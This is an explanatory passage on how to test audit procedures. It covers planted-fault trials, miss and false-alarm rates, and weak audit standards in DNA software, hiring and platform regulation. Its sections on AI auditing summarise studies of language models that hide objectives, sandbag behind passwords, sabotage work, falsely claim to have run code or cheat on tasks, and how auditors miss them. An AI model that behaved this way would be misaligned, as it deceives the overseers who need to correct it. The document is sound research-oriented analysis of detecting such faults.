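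The trials also don't show how many problems the auditors missed. When the Court passed the algorithm that matches traffic fines to vehicles, either the algorithm had no serious fault or the auditors had overlooked one. Readers can't tell which from the published results, because nobody had a complete list of the algorithm's faults before the audit began.

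## Can an audit procedure be tested against known faults?

A trial's organisers can know every fault that matters if they create the faults themselves. They plant a fault in a working system and give the system to auditors who don't know what the fault is. They also hand over some sound systems, without saying how many. They then compare the audit reports with their own list:

miss rate = planted faults that auditors did not report ÷ all planted faults

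false alarm rate = sound systems that auditors reported as faulty ÷ all sound systems

### Precedents in software and laboratories

Programmers use mutation testing to check whether their tests would catch mistakes. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to", and runs the tests on every copy. If the tests fail on 170 of 200 copies, they have caught 85% of the changes. Some of the other 30 copies may behave exactly like the original, and someone has to remove those from the count.

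Laboratories use proficiency testing. An organiser sends many laboratories samples of the same water, for example, with a known amount of lead. Each laboratory analyses its sample and reports a figure, which the organiser often converts to a score:

z = (reported value − known value) ÷ expected spread between laboratories

If the water contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre and the expected spread is 1, a laboratory that reports 13.5 gets a score of 3.5. Organisers usually treat a score of 3 or more, in either direction, as unsatisfactory. They can also send water without lead to check for false alarms. Laboratories may take extra care when they know a sample is a test, so some organisers disguise samples as ordinary work.

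Mutation testing checks a procedure that a computer carries out, while proficiency testing also checks the people doing the work. A trial of an audit framework has to check both the procedure and the auditors, because auditors may miss a fault that the written steps would have revealed.

### What the error rates mean

Suppose 10% of systems are faulty, and an audit catches 80% of faulty systems and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones. Of 1,000 systems, 100 are faulty, and the audit fails 80 of them and passes 20. It also fails 90 of the 900 sound systems and passes 810.

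faulty systems among those passed = 20 ÷ (20 + 810) = 2.4%

faulty systems among those failed = 80 ÷ (80 + 90) = 47%

A pass is therefore fairly reassuring, but more than half of the failed systems are sound. These figures depend heavily on how common faults are, even if the auditors are equally good each time:

| Faulty before the audit | Faulty among those passed | Faulty among those failed |
|---|---|---|
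| 1% | 0.2% | 7% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 50% | 18% | 89% |

Organisers of these trials often plant faults in at least half of the systems. An auditor's alarms will therefore be right more often in the trial than in ordinary work, where faults are rarer.

Small trials also leave the miss rate uncertain. Suppose auditors find all 20 planted faults. If their true miss rate were 14%, they would still have about a 5% chance of doing so:

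(1 − 0.14)^20 ≈ 5%

At the usual 95% confidence level, the true miss rate could therefore be as high as about 14%. The auditors would have to find 59 faults without a miss to lower that limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%. The faults must also differ, because finding the same wrong income limit in 59 copies of a benefits tree shows only that an auditor can find that error.

### The hidden-objective study

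*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, describes a trial of this kind with a language model. The researchers trained the model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in its training, even where a grader's preferences were mistaken, and to keep this objective secret. One symptom was that the model recommended bottled water too often, but an auditor who reported only that habit would have missed the objective that caused it.

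Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's parameters and its training data, while the fourth could only send queries. This suggests that access helped, but only one team lacked it, so a difference in skill could also explain the result. The trial also couldn't measure false alarms, because all four teams examined the same faulty model.

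People can't repeat such a trial once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI auditors that can start afresh each time. One solved the same puzzle in 13% of attempts, often getting stuck on an early theory. When the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The researchers had used this puzzle while developing the auditor, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar model. A different AI auditor, built to search broadly for bad behaviour, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many conversations it flagged.

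### Trials with sound models mixed in

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models for auditors to examine. Two of the models sandbagged, meaning they performed worse than they could. They did badly on some tests unless the question contained a password. The other three were sound, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

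The auditors had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, try different instructions and examine internal calculations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three sound models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they got two right. Guessing would have done slightly better on average. Retraining on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the sound models too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging.

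A trial at Anthropic went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two sound ones. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who did not know which models were which, then had two hours to judge the models and got all five right.

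The agent's summary and average scores had exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual conversations, and it was lost when the agent averaged the scores of thousands of them. Bowman found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

The sabotaging models were easy targets because the researchers had not trained them to hide what they did. The trial also included only five models. The audit missed none of the three faulty ones and raised no false alarms on the two sound ones, but with so few models, the true miss rate could still be as high as 63% and the false alarm rate as high as 78%.

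### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much larger set of 56 language models. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

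An AI auditor investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The auditor asks questions and sets instructions | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | A second AI model writes many fragments for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
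| User sampling with a helper | The audited model writes what a user might say | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The helper writes the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Petri | The auditor reads conversations from another automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool alters internal calculations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Without the helper, they did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the auditor used them badly. The auditor never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the investigations that offered it. Honesty steering did harm because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them.

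Success in one setting often failed to carry over to another. Averaged across all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. Tools that examine a model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier models, but did slightly worse than chat alone on models with the stronger training. Someone who tested only the easier models would have recommended tools that didn't help on the harder ones.

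AuditBench measures misses but not false alarms, because all its models have a planted behaviour. Its scoring also allows nine wrong guesses for every right one, and a company would have a low opinion of an audit in which nine of ten findings were false.

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found that an AI auditor often reported hidden behaviour in an ordinary model that had none. They gave the auditor 50 of the model's answers and asked it to describe the hidden behaviour or say that there was none. The auditor correctly said "none" in 8% of trials when their instructions forbade the model to deny having a goal, and in 49% and 53% under two other sets of instructions. The false alarm rate therefore ranged from 47% to 92%. These trials all used one model, and the rate might differ for other sound models.

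The miss rate also depends on how exact a finding must be to count. Prasanna and colleagues audited models that they had trained to imitate AuditBench models. The auditor typically noticed that one model promoted animal welfare but missed that it withheld information from users who might harm animals. Organisers should decide before the trial whether noticing only part of a fault counts as finding it.

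### From planted faults to natural ones

A miss rate from planted faults is useful only if natural faults are about as hard to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, give reasons to doubt that they are. They used seven methods to train 61 small models, giving each model one of three harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

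Four techniques for examining a model's internals still gave very different results depending on how the researchers had planted the habit. The habit was often harder to find when they had mixed it into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise. It was usually much harder still to find when they had trained a fresh model on a faulty model's answers. A detection rate therefore depends partly on how the organisers plant the fault.

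Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the system. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 models from an earlier set and found that the quality of their ordinary conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's. When they retrained the models more gently, one common technique recovered the planted rule more accurately in those whose general abilities had improved most, although one might expect damage to make the fault easier to find. They also planted biases in medical models, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient was a woman, and auditors' success again varied with the side effects.

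Sometimes the planted fault is barely present. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models and found the planted behaviour clearly present in only seven. If auditors report nothing wrong with one of the other six, organisers shouldn't automatically count that as a miss.

Kane and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that a method can work on both planted and natural faults. They retrain a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour, on the theory that a model which already has the behaviour will pick it up more easily. This distinguished the seven AuditBench models from an ordinary one. It also worked on a fault that nobody had planted, in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Adjusting 5% of the available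 parameters brought Qwen's false claims to 64% of their level after full retraining. For two behaviours that Qwen isn't known to have, the figure was zero. But the researchers already knew about the natural fault, and they did not establish how often the method misses faults or raises false alarms.

Faults that arise as side effects may be harder to find. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model to cheat on tasks. The model then joined in simulated versions of recent unauthorised cyberattacks, which the version without this training never did. Even so, the researchers found it very hard to tell from normal behavioural tests that anything was wrong.

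Auditors who miss a simple planted fault that nobody tried to hide will probably miss similar natural faults. Finding the planted fault is weaker evidence that they would catch natural ones, which may appear less often or leave fewer traces. Misses are harder to interpret in trials like the one by Taylor and colleagues, where an opposing team designed the models to fool the auditors, because few accidental faults would be so well hidden.

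Organisers can avoid some of these problems by reusing faults that occurred naturally. If an office corrected its benefits tree last year, the organisers can give auditors the earlier version. They would know the fault without having invented it, though a collection of such cases would leave out faults that nobody has found.

### Trials for the benefits tree and the face gate

Planting faults in the benefits tree would take little work, because a program could change an income limit, swap two routes or remove the question about disability. The organisers would run each altered tree on a large set of forms and discard any that gave the same routes as the original. With 20 faulty trees and 20 sound ones, they could estimate both error rates at least roughly.

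An auditor can try all 1,024 combinations of answers and still miss a fault. Suppose the rules set the income limit at 1,500 a month, but the altered tree uses 1,450. If the auditor's test forms all have incomes of 1,000 or 2,000, they will all follow the correct route. A trial would reveal this weakness, and the framework could then require test incomes just above and below each limit.

The trial should also include faults outside the tree, such as a former employee who can still edit it, since poor access control was the most common problem in the Dutch audits. The organisers would need a mock office for these faults, with records to inspect and staff to interview.

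Anyone testing an audit procedure on a face-recognition gate should use a test entrance and volunteers, because a weakened gate at a real building could admit strangers. They could lower the threshold for a match, dim the lights, attach the wrong photographs to some passes or install software trained on few older people's faces. Before the audit, they would measure each version's error rates over many thousands of entries. They could then score each auditor's estimates against those rates, as well as scoring the verdicts.

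The organisers should also record how many entries each auditor observed, so they can tell whether a miss came from a small sample or a poor procedure.

Neither trial would reveal the miss rate for the other system. The two audits might use the same form, but finding a wrong income limit takes different skills and tests from finding a camera that works badly in dim light. Suppose auditors found all 60 planted faults, 20 in each of the three example systems. The combined results would put an upper limit of about 5% on the miss rate, but only for future work with the same mix of systems. For face gates alone, the upper limit would be 14%. Miss rates for checks on access rights and approvals are more likely to carry over, because auditors do these checks in much the same way for every system. For the technical tests, a framework's designers would have to run a separate trial for each technology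 and publish each miss rate.

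## Why can an audit meet its standard and still miss the problem?

A trial with planted faults can show whether a procedure finds problems, but auditors may never use a good procedure if their standard doesn't require one. Suppose a standard for face-recognition gates requires the owner to "consider" the effect of poor lighting. The owner could comply by writing one sentence about lighting, even if poor lighting still causes the gate to refuse employees every night.

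The most detailed evidence of this problem comes from forensic science. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared a US standard for testing DNA software with five reports from laboratories that had tested such software.

### Software for DNA mixtures

A swab from a crime scene often contains DNA from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software compares the mixture with a suspect's DNA and calculates a likelihood ratio, the same kind of figure that forensic examiners use for faces. A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed to the sample, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, reported in March 2025 that 91 US laboratories used it and that laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

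An analyst has to enter an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample, and a wrong estimate can change the ratio greatly. The software also works less well when the sample contains little DNA, when sunlight has degraded the DNA, or when the contributors are related and so share many of the DNA variants that the laboratory compares.

US laboratories must therefore test the software themselves before using it in criminal cases. ASB 018, which the American Academy of Forensic Sciences Standards Board published in 2020, sets requirements for these tests. Jin and colleagues treat the tests as audits. The main aim is to limit the software's use to the kinds of sample for which the laboratory has shown that it works.

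Judges rely on the software's tested limits when deciding whether to admit its results. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, the courts excluded the results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court treated compliance with published standards, including the board's, as a reason to admit the results. If a laboratory can comply without finding the software's limits, compliance may help to convict someone on unreliable evidence.

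### Five reports that could pass

Jin and colleagues found five reports in a public repository, although they would expect about 100 to exist. Two came from New York City's medical examiner and one each from Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County, Florida. All five reports concern versions of STRmix.

The researchers first listed everything that laboratories "shall" do under the standard, and looked for a passage in each report that could satisfy each requirement. Where the wording was ambiguous, they chose the most permissive reading. On that reading, all five reports complied. They then worked out the standard's aims from its text and factsheet, and compared the reports with those aims at five stages of an audit. The reports fell short at every stage.

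| Stage | Aim of the standard | What some or all of the reports show | Wording that allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test the software together with the analyst | Two laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors | "Include" an evaluation of user inputs, as a separate item |
| Expectations | Define acceptable performance in advance | Results were "high", "close" or "as expected" | "Address" accuracy and other measures |
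| Testing | Measure performance on enough samples of many kinds | One laboratory checked consistency on a single mixture | "Sufficient" studies, with no definition |
| Judgement | Use errors to set limits on the software's use | No report set a limit by type of sample | "Limitations", with no definition and no duty to state them |
| Reporting | Let outsiders check the work | Vague descriptions of the samples | "It is incumbent upon" laboratories, instead of "shall" |

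The permissive reading limits what the study can show, because an accreditation body might have rejected some of these reports. Only Maryland's report claimed to comply with ASB 018, and three of the others came out before the standard did. The board had not listed its aims, so the researchers had to infer them. Two of the researchers also often testify as experts in cases involving such software. But the early reports also support the researchers' argument, because if laboratories could meet the standard with work they had finished before it existed, the standard did not require them to improve.

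### How the wording allowed it

An audit can miss a problem when its standard lists related matters separately. ASB 018 has one requirement about performance and another about the analyst's inputs, such as the number of contributors to a DNA sample. A laboratory can meet the first by measuring error rates using the true number of contributors, and the second by changing that number in a separate exercise and noting whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls. It would still not know how often analysts' mistakes lead to wrong results.

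Those mistakes are common. In one New York test, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software wrongly excluded some true contributors as a result. Palm Beach and Maryland supplied the true number, so their tests could not have found this problem. The same New York report stated that a trained analyst would notice certain odd results and correct them, but the laboratory had not tested whether analysts did.

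Undefined terms also made it hard for a laboratory to fail. An early New York report described repeated results as "close" because most were within a factor of ten of each other. By that definition, likelihood ratios of 5,000 and 50,000 from the same sample would be close. In Maryland's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%. The laboratory still concluded that the software had performed as expected, although it had not published any expectation that those figures could have contradicted.

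The laboratories also tested very different numbers of samples, because the standard gives no minimum and doesn't require them to justify their choice. Maryland used 17 five-person mixtures to measure the software's error rates, while New York used 40 in its later test. If we count each mixture as one trial, a program that made no errors on 17 mixtures could still have a true error rate as high as about 16%. With 40, the limit would be about 7%. Palm Beach did not separately check whether its new version gave consistent results, and relied partly on its tests of an older one.

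The most serious omission is that laboratories don't have to limit their use of the software based on the errors they find. After finding several false negatives, Colorado's report advised analysts to "exhibit caution" in similar situations. New York's later report treated ratios between 0.001 and 1,000 as inconclusive, which keeps weak results from counting for or against a defendant. But this rule doesn't prevent extreme false positives, which can occur when a suspect shares many DNA variants with a true contributor. To prevent those, the laboratory would have to stop using the software on the kinds of sample that produce them.

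The standard is also unclear about who must do the work. Colorado's report opens with a memo stating that ESR, the organisation that developed STRmix, had submitted the summary and data. If the developer's staff chose the inputs, the test may reveal little about how the laboratory's own analysts would use the software.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent bias audit and publish a summary. The auditor calculates the impact ratios described earlier. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the city's rules require the auditor to replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

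An employer may care only about the highest scores. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 51% of the men and 49% of the women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 49 ÷ 51 = 0.96, which looks fine. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, made up of 13% of the men and 7% of the women, the ratio for interviews is 7 ÷ 13 = 0.54. An auditor could do the required calculation at the median correctly and still miss this gap.

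The law doesn't set a pass mark either. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.54 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If the tool's score counts for 30% of a decision and the interview for 40%, the employer can conclude that it doesn't need an audit, and outsiders can rarely check those weights.

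In a 2024 study of 391 employers, Wright and colleagues found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted the required notices to applicants. The others might have broken the law, used no such tool or decided that their tool fell outside the rules. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because the public information doesn't show which explanation is right. Even the official reviewers, the city agency and the state comptroller, reached different findings about compliance.

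### Audits of social media platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines four reports from the first round, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accountancy firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

EU rules require an auditor's evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but don't specify how much is enough. The auditors used very different methods to check the same three duties.

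| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform chooses content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the setting was available and easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Show no ads based on profiling to users who are known, with reasonable certainty, to be minors | Reported that the platform sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure | Accepted the age that users state | Did not examine how the platform determines age |
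| Show no ads based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Noted who was responsible for the data by contract | Tested that the platform blocked forbidden keywords |

An auditor can confirm that a setting exists without learning whether it changes what users see. Facebook and Instagram showed no profiled ads to users they identified as minors, but a 14-year-old who claims to be 21 would still receive them. TikTok's keyword filter might stop an advertiser from targeting "diabetes", but not from reaching people who often watch videos about insulin.

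KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted it lacked evidence. The other platforms' auditors gave positive conclusions, although they faced similar difficulties and in some cases published less support for their findings. TikTok may simply have had the most candid auditor, but a reader who compared only the verdicts might think it was the worst platform. KPMG gave no opinion on TikTok's wider duty to protect minors because the European Commission already had proceedings open.

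Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. The nearly identical reports on Facebook and Instagram are still concerning because people use the two platforms differently.

### Testing what a platform does

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to add behavioural tests. An auditor creates accounts, has software or people use them as real users might, and records what the platform shows them. This method is close to the audit study, from which algorithm auditing partly grew, and it doesn't depend on the platform's explanations, which can be wrong. In an earlier study they cite, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

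To test the rule on advertising to minors, Solarova and colleagues suggest using two sets of accounts that differ only in age, 14 to 17 and 18 to 25. Each account has an interest, such as gaming or fitness, and builds a history of watching videos about it. The accounts then use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days, while the auditor counts ads related to each account's interest. If the minors do not see significantly fewer of these ads than the adults, they would conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

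That rule could clear a platform that breaks the law. Suppose 60% of the ads that adults see match their interests, compared with 40% for minors, when only 10% would match by chance. With enough ads, the difference between the two age groups is statistically significant, so the platform passes. But it is clearly still profiling minors. The auditor should also compare minors who like gaming with minors who like fitness, counting the ads each group sees while watching the same videos. If the gamers see more ads for games, the platform is probably using their history.

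Behavioural tests have practical limits too. Auditors need new software for each platform and often for each question, the simulated users behave less naturally than real ones, and researchers have found such audits hard to replicate. The tests also can't show who approved a change or whether the platform keeps its data secure. Solarova and colleagues therefore propose behavioural tests as an addition to conventional audits. They work on this kind of testing themselves and acknowledge that their background may lead them to emphasise technical gaps.

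### The White House accord

The US federal government has asked the leading AI companies to hire auditors without settling how the auditors should work. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

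Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised to set up "robust internal controls", have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether these steps could later become law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the accord a self-regulatory framework.

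The accord had no deadlines at first, but on 3 December the White House published dates that the companies had agreed with its AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it must put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it aims to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

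The order of these deadlines is a problem because the companies can hire their auditors a month before they have set the standards for the controls that the auditors will assess. The companies will also write those standards themselves, so an auditor could confirm that a company follows its own rules even if the rules omit the most serious risks. Wheeler (2026) similarly objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

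Audit firms have criticised the accord as well. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. For example, one could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree a scope that leaves out its largest risks. Desai would require minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and an independent review of the auditor's work.

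Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and says so in the article. Stricter qualifications could bring Schellman more business and keep out cheaper competitors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, acknowledges this interest, arguing that a credible market protects both the public and careful auditors, whom competitors can undercut by doing less. The commercial interest doesn't make the criticism wrong, and Wheeler, who writes for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, shares part of the criticism. But the interest is a reason to ask for evidence that a particular qualification makes auditors better at finding faults.

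State law can add duties that the accord lacks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. Unlike the accord's duties, these are enforceable, but the law as enacted did not require developers to commission an outside audit.

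### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Audit washing occurs when an audit gives false assurance about an inadequate system, and it can happen without anyone lying. A laboratory can describe its tests accurately, claim compliance with ASB 018 and still leave a judge with the false impression that someone has established the software's limits.

The risk is greater when the organisation under audit chooses and pays the auditor, as platforms do under the Digital Services Act and AI companies will under the accord. Suppose one firm spends three months testing a platform and reports that it could not verify two of the controls, while another spends three weeks and reports no problems. The second audit costs less and is more favourable to the platform, which gives the platform reason to hire that firm next year. Solarova and colleagues cite research that calls this kind of dependence "audit capture".

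Alternatives include rotating audit firms, setting up publicly funded auditors and using adversarial audits, carried out by someone with an interest in finding faults. Rotation would give each firm less reason to protect a long relationship with the platform, although a firm might still want a reputation for being easy to work with. A public body wouldn't depend on the platform for income, but it would need staff who understand the systems and a government willing to publish unfavorable findings.

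In criminal courts, defence lawyers already have every reason to look for faults, such as samples that a laboratory left out of its tests. But vague reporting makes this harder. One New York report plotted the results for people who had not contributed to the samples, and the plots showed several false positives, but it did not list the exact figures. A defence expert could see that there were errors but could not analyse them properly.

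Changing who pays the auditor would not fix a weak standard. An auditor with no financial tie to the laboratory could still find that the laboratory had "considered" the number of contributors. The auditor would then have to report compliance, unless the standard also required a judgment of whether the work was good enough.

### Exact tests or room for judgement?

One remedy is to specify exact tests. If ASB 018 required 100 five-person mixtures and a false positive rate below 0.5%, a laboratory could not pass with 17 mixtures and an undefined "high" level of performance. Different auditors would also be more likely to reach the same verdict. Lam's criterion audit depends on requirements like these, which an auditor can clearly judge as met or unmet.

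But a number that suits one organisation may not suit another. A laboratory that never analyses five-person mixtures would waste time on these tests, while one that often handles mixtures from relatives would need tests that the rule doesn't include. Exact rules can also go out of date. By the time Solarova and colleagues wrote their paper, TikTok had removed the explanations that the earlier study had found misleading, so a rule requiring auditors to test them would already have been useless. Solarova and colleagues warn that too much standardisation could produce rules that cannot adapt to different platforms or new algorithms.

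Fixed tests also encourage box-ticking, as Marks warned about compliance checklists. For example, an employer in New York can publish the required ratio without examining the people it interviews.

Jin and colleagues suggest keeping some flexibility by making a standard exact about what people must do while letting them choose the figures. ASB 018 could require each laboratory to set its own error limit in advance, in terms that the results could contradict, without setting one limit for every laboratory. It could also require each laboratory to state which samples it intends to analyse and then test that whole range, without making everyone test five-person mixtures.

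The table applies these options to the face gate.

| Type of rule | Requirement | The least that the owner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | "Consider the effect of lighting on the gate" | Write a sentence about lighting |
| Exact figures | "Record 5,000 entries in daylight and wrongly refuse no more than 1.5%" | Pass in daylight and ignore the night |
| Exact steps | "List the lighting in which the gate will operate, publish a limit on wrongful refusals, have someone other than the supplier measure the rate in each condition, and post a receptionist wherever the rate is above the limit" | Publish a very lenient limit |

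The third rule is the best of the three, but if the owner sets a limit of 20%, the gate can still pass the audit while turning away one employee in five. The limit would at least be public, so employees could object to it. A regulator or an employees' representative could set the limit instead, for the reasons given earlier about suppliers choosing their own pass marks.

Jin and colleagues recommend that standards bodies state their goal for each stage of an audit, then check whether the requirements would achieve it. For each requirement, they should work out the least that someone could do to comply. They should also name who is responsible for each task and include the steps that later ones depend on. In the DNA case, for example, a laboratory can't show that its samples are representative until it has said what they should represent.

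They would also bring in people who will not use the standard. Laboratories may want tests that save time, while molecular biologists may ask for more varied samples and defence lawyers for fuller records. Jin and colleagues warn against giving too much weight to users' convenience, because a standard that fits existing practice perfectly won't change it.

Desai adds that the requirements must be affordable for smaller developers and should match the risks. A new service from the AICPA, a professional body for accountants, and AIUC, which runs a certification scheme for AI agents, combines an examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its agents. Testers repeat the technical tests every quarter to keep the audit from going out of date, and the tests can change as new risks appear. But Desai cautions that a stronger method doesn't guarantee a competent or independent assessor.

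A standards body could test its wording before publication, much as organisers test an audit procedure with planted faults. It could give the draft to a team whose system has a known fault, such as a face-recognition gate that works badly in the dark, and ask the team to comply with as little work as possible. If the team can produce a compliant report that doesn't mention the fault, the drafters will know which requirements to rewrite.

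## How much delay do the checks add, and can it be reduced?

An audit can hold up a release in four ways. The developer may have to wait for an auditor to become free, the auditor needs time to gather evidence, the tests take time to run, and a system that fails needs repair and retesting.

The checks would delay the three running examples at different steps. A computer can run all 1,024 combinations of answers through the benefits tree in seconds, but someone first has to work out the correct route for each one from the benefit rules. At five minutes each, that takes about 85 hours. The language model can produce the 3,000 answers in the earlier refund test overnight, but two graders who spend two minutes on every answer would each need 100 hours.

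Extra staff would speed up both of those audits. They would help less at the face gate, where the auditor has to wait for employees to come through. In a building with 2,000 entries a day, a group that makes 10% of the entries produces 200 a day, so the auditor needs 25 working days to record 5,000 of them. Having a few volunteers walk through repeatedly would be quicker but less informative.

### A formula for the delay

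For a system that has to pass several stage gates, the average delay is

expected delay = sum over all gates of (waiting time + review time + chance of failure × repair time)

Review time covers both gathering evidence and testing, and repair time includes the retest. Suppose a system has three gates. Each has a one-week wait, a two-week review and a 20% chance of a four-week repair. Each gate then adds

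1 + 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.8 weeks

and three gates in sequence add 11.4 weeks. If the first two audits run alongside development without holding it up, only the last one delays the release, and the total falls to 3.8 weeks. That assumes the developers can also make any early repairs without stopping other work. If they have to stop for repairs, the expected delay is 3.8 + 2 × 0.8 = 5.4 weeks.

The average conceals a wide spread. If failures at the three gates are independent, the possible delays in sequence are:

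| Gates failed | Chance | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 9 weeks |
| One | 38% | 13 weeks |
| Two | 10% | 17 weeks |
| Three | 1% | 21 weeks |

A developer who allowed 11.4 weeks for the audits would miss the launch date almost half the time. The formula also assumes that every repair works. If each repaired system must rejoin the queue for a full review, and fails again 20% of the time, the average rises from 3.8 to 4.75 weeks per gate.

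In this example, reviews take 6 of the 11.4 weeks, so faster testing would save the most time. A developer with poor controls might fail 80% of the time instead of 20%. The expected delay would then be 18.6 weeks, including 9.6 for repairs, so that developer would save more time by making fewer mistakes than by finding a faster auditor.

### Measured review times

Some evaluators of the most capable AI models have published their access dates. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* describes the tests of GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. The evaluator METR received access on 10 July, four weeks before the release. It spent three weeks on active work and shared preliminary results on 1 August. This window was apparently the longest documented among the recent models compared.

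Other evaluators had much less time. SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology that someone could misuse, had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company's account of its safety tests, appeared two weeks later.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for testing most of the serious risks it covers. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for systems that are substantially new. METR's testing window for GPT-5 was barely 20 business days, and SecureBio's for GPT-5.5 was six weekdays.

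These windows don't measure delay, because OpenAI may have spent the four weeks before GPT-5's release preparing for the launch, in which case METR's tests may have added no delay. A window may also be short only because the developer had already fixed the launch date, which would make it a poor guide to how long a thorough test would take.

When time runs short, retesting is an easy step to drop. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that testing revealed a problem with the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external testing campaigns confirmed the final version blocked every verified, serious method of getting help with cyberattacks. But the UK AI Security Institute could not run proper tests to verify this. The model was released without the delay of an independent retest, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's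 word.

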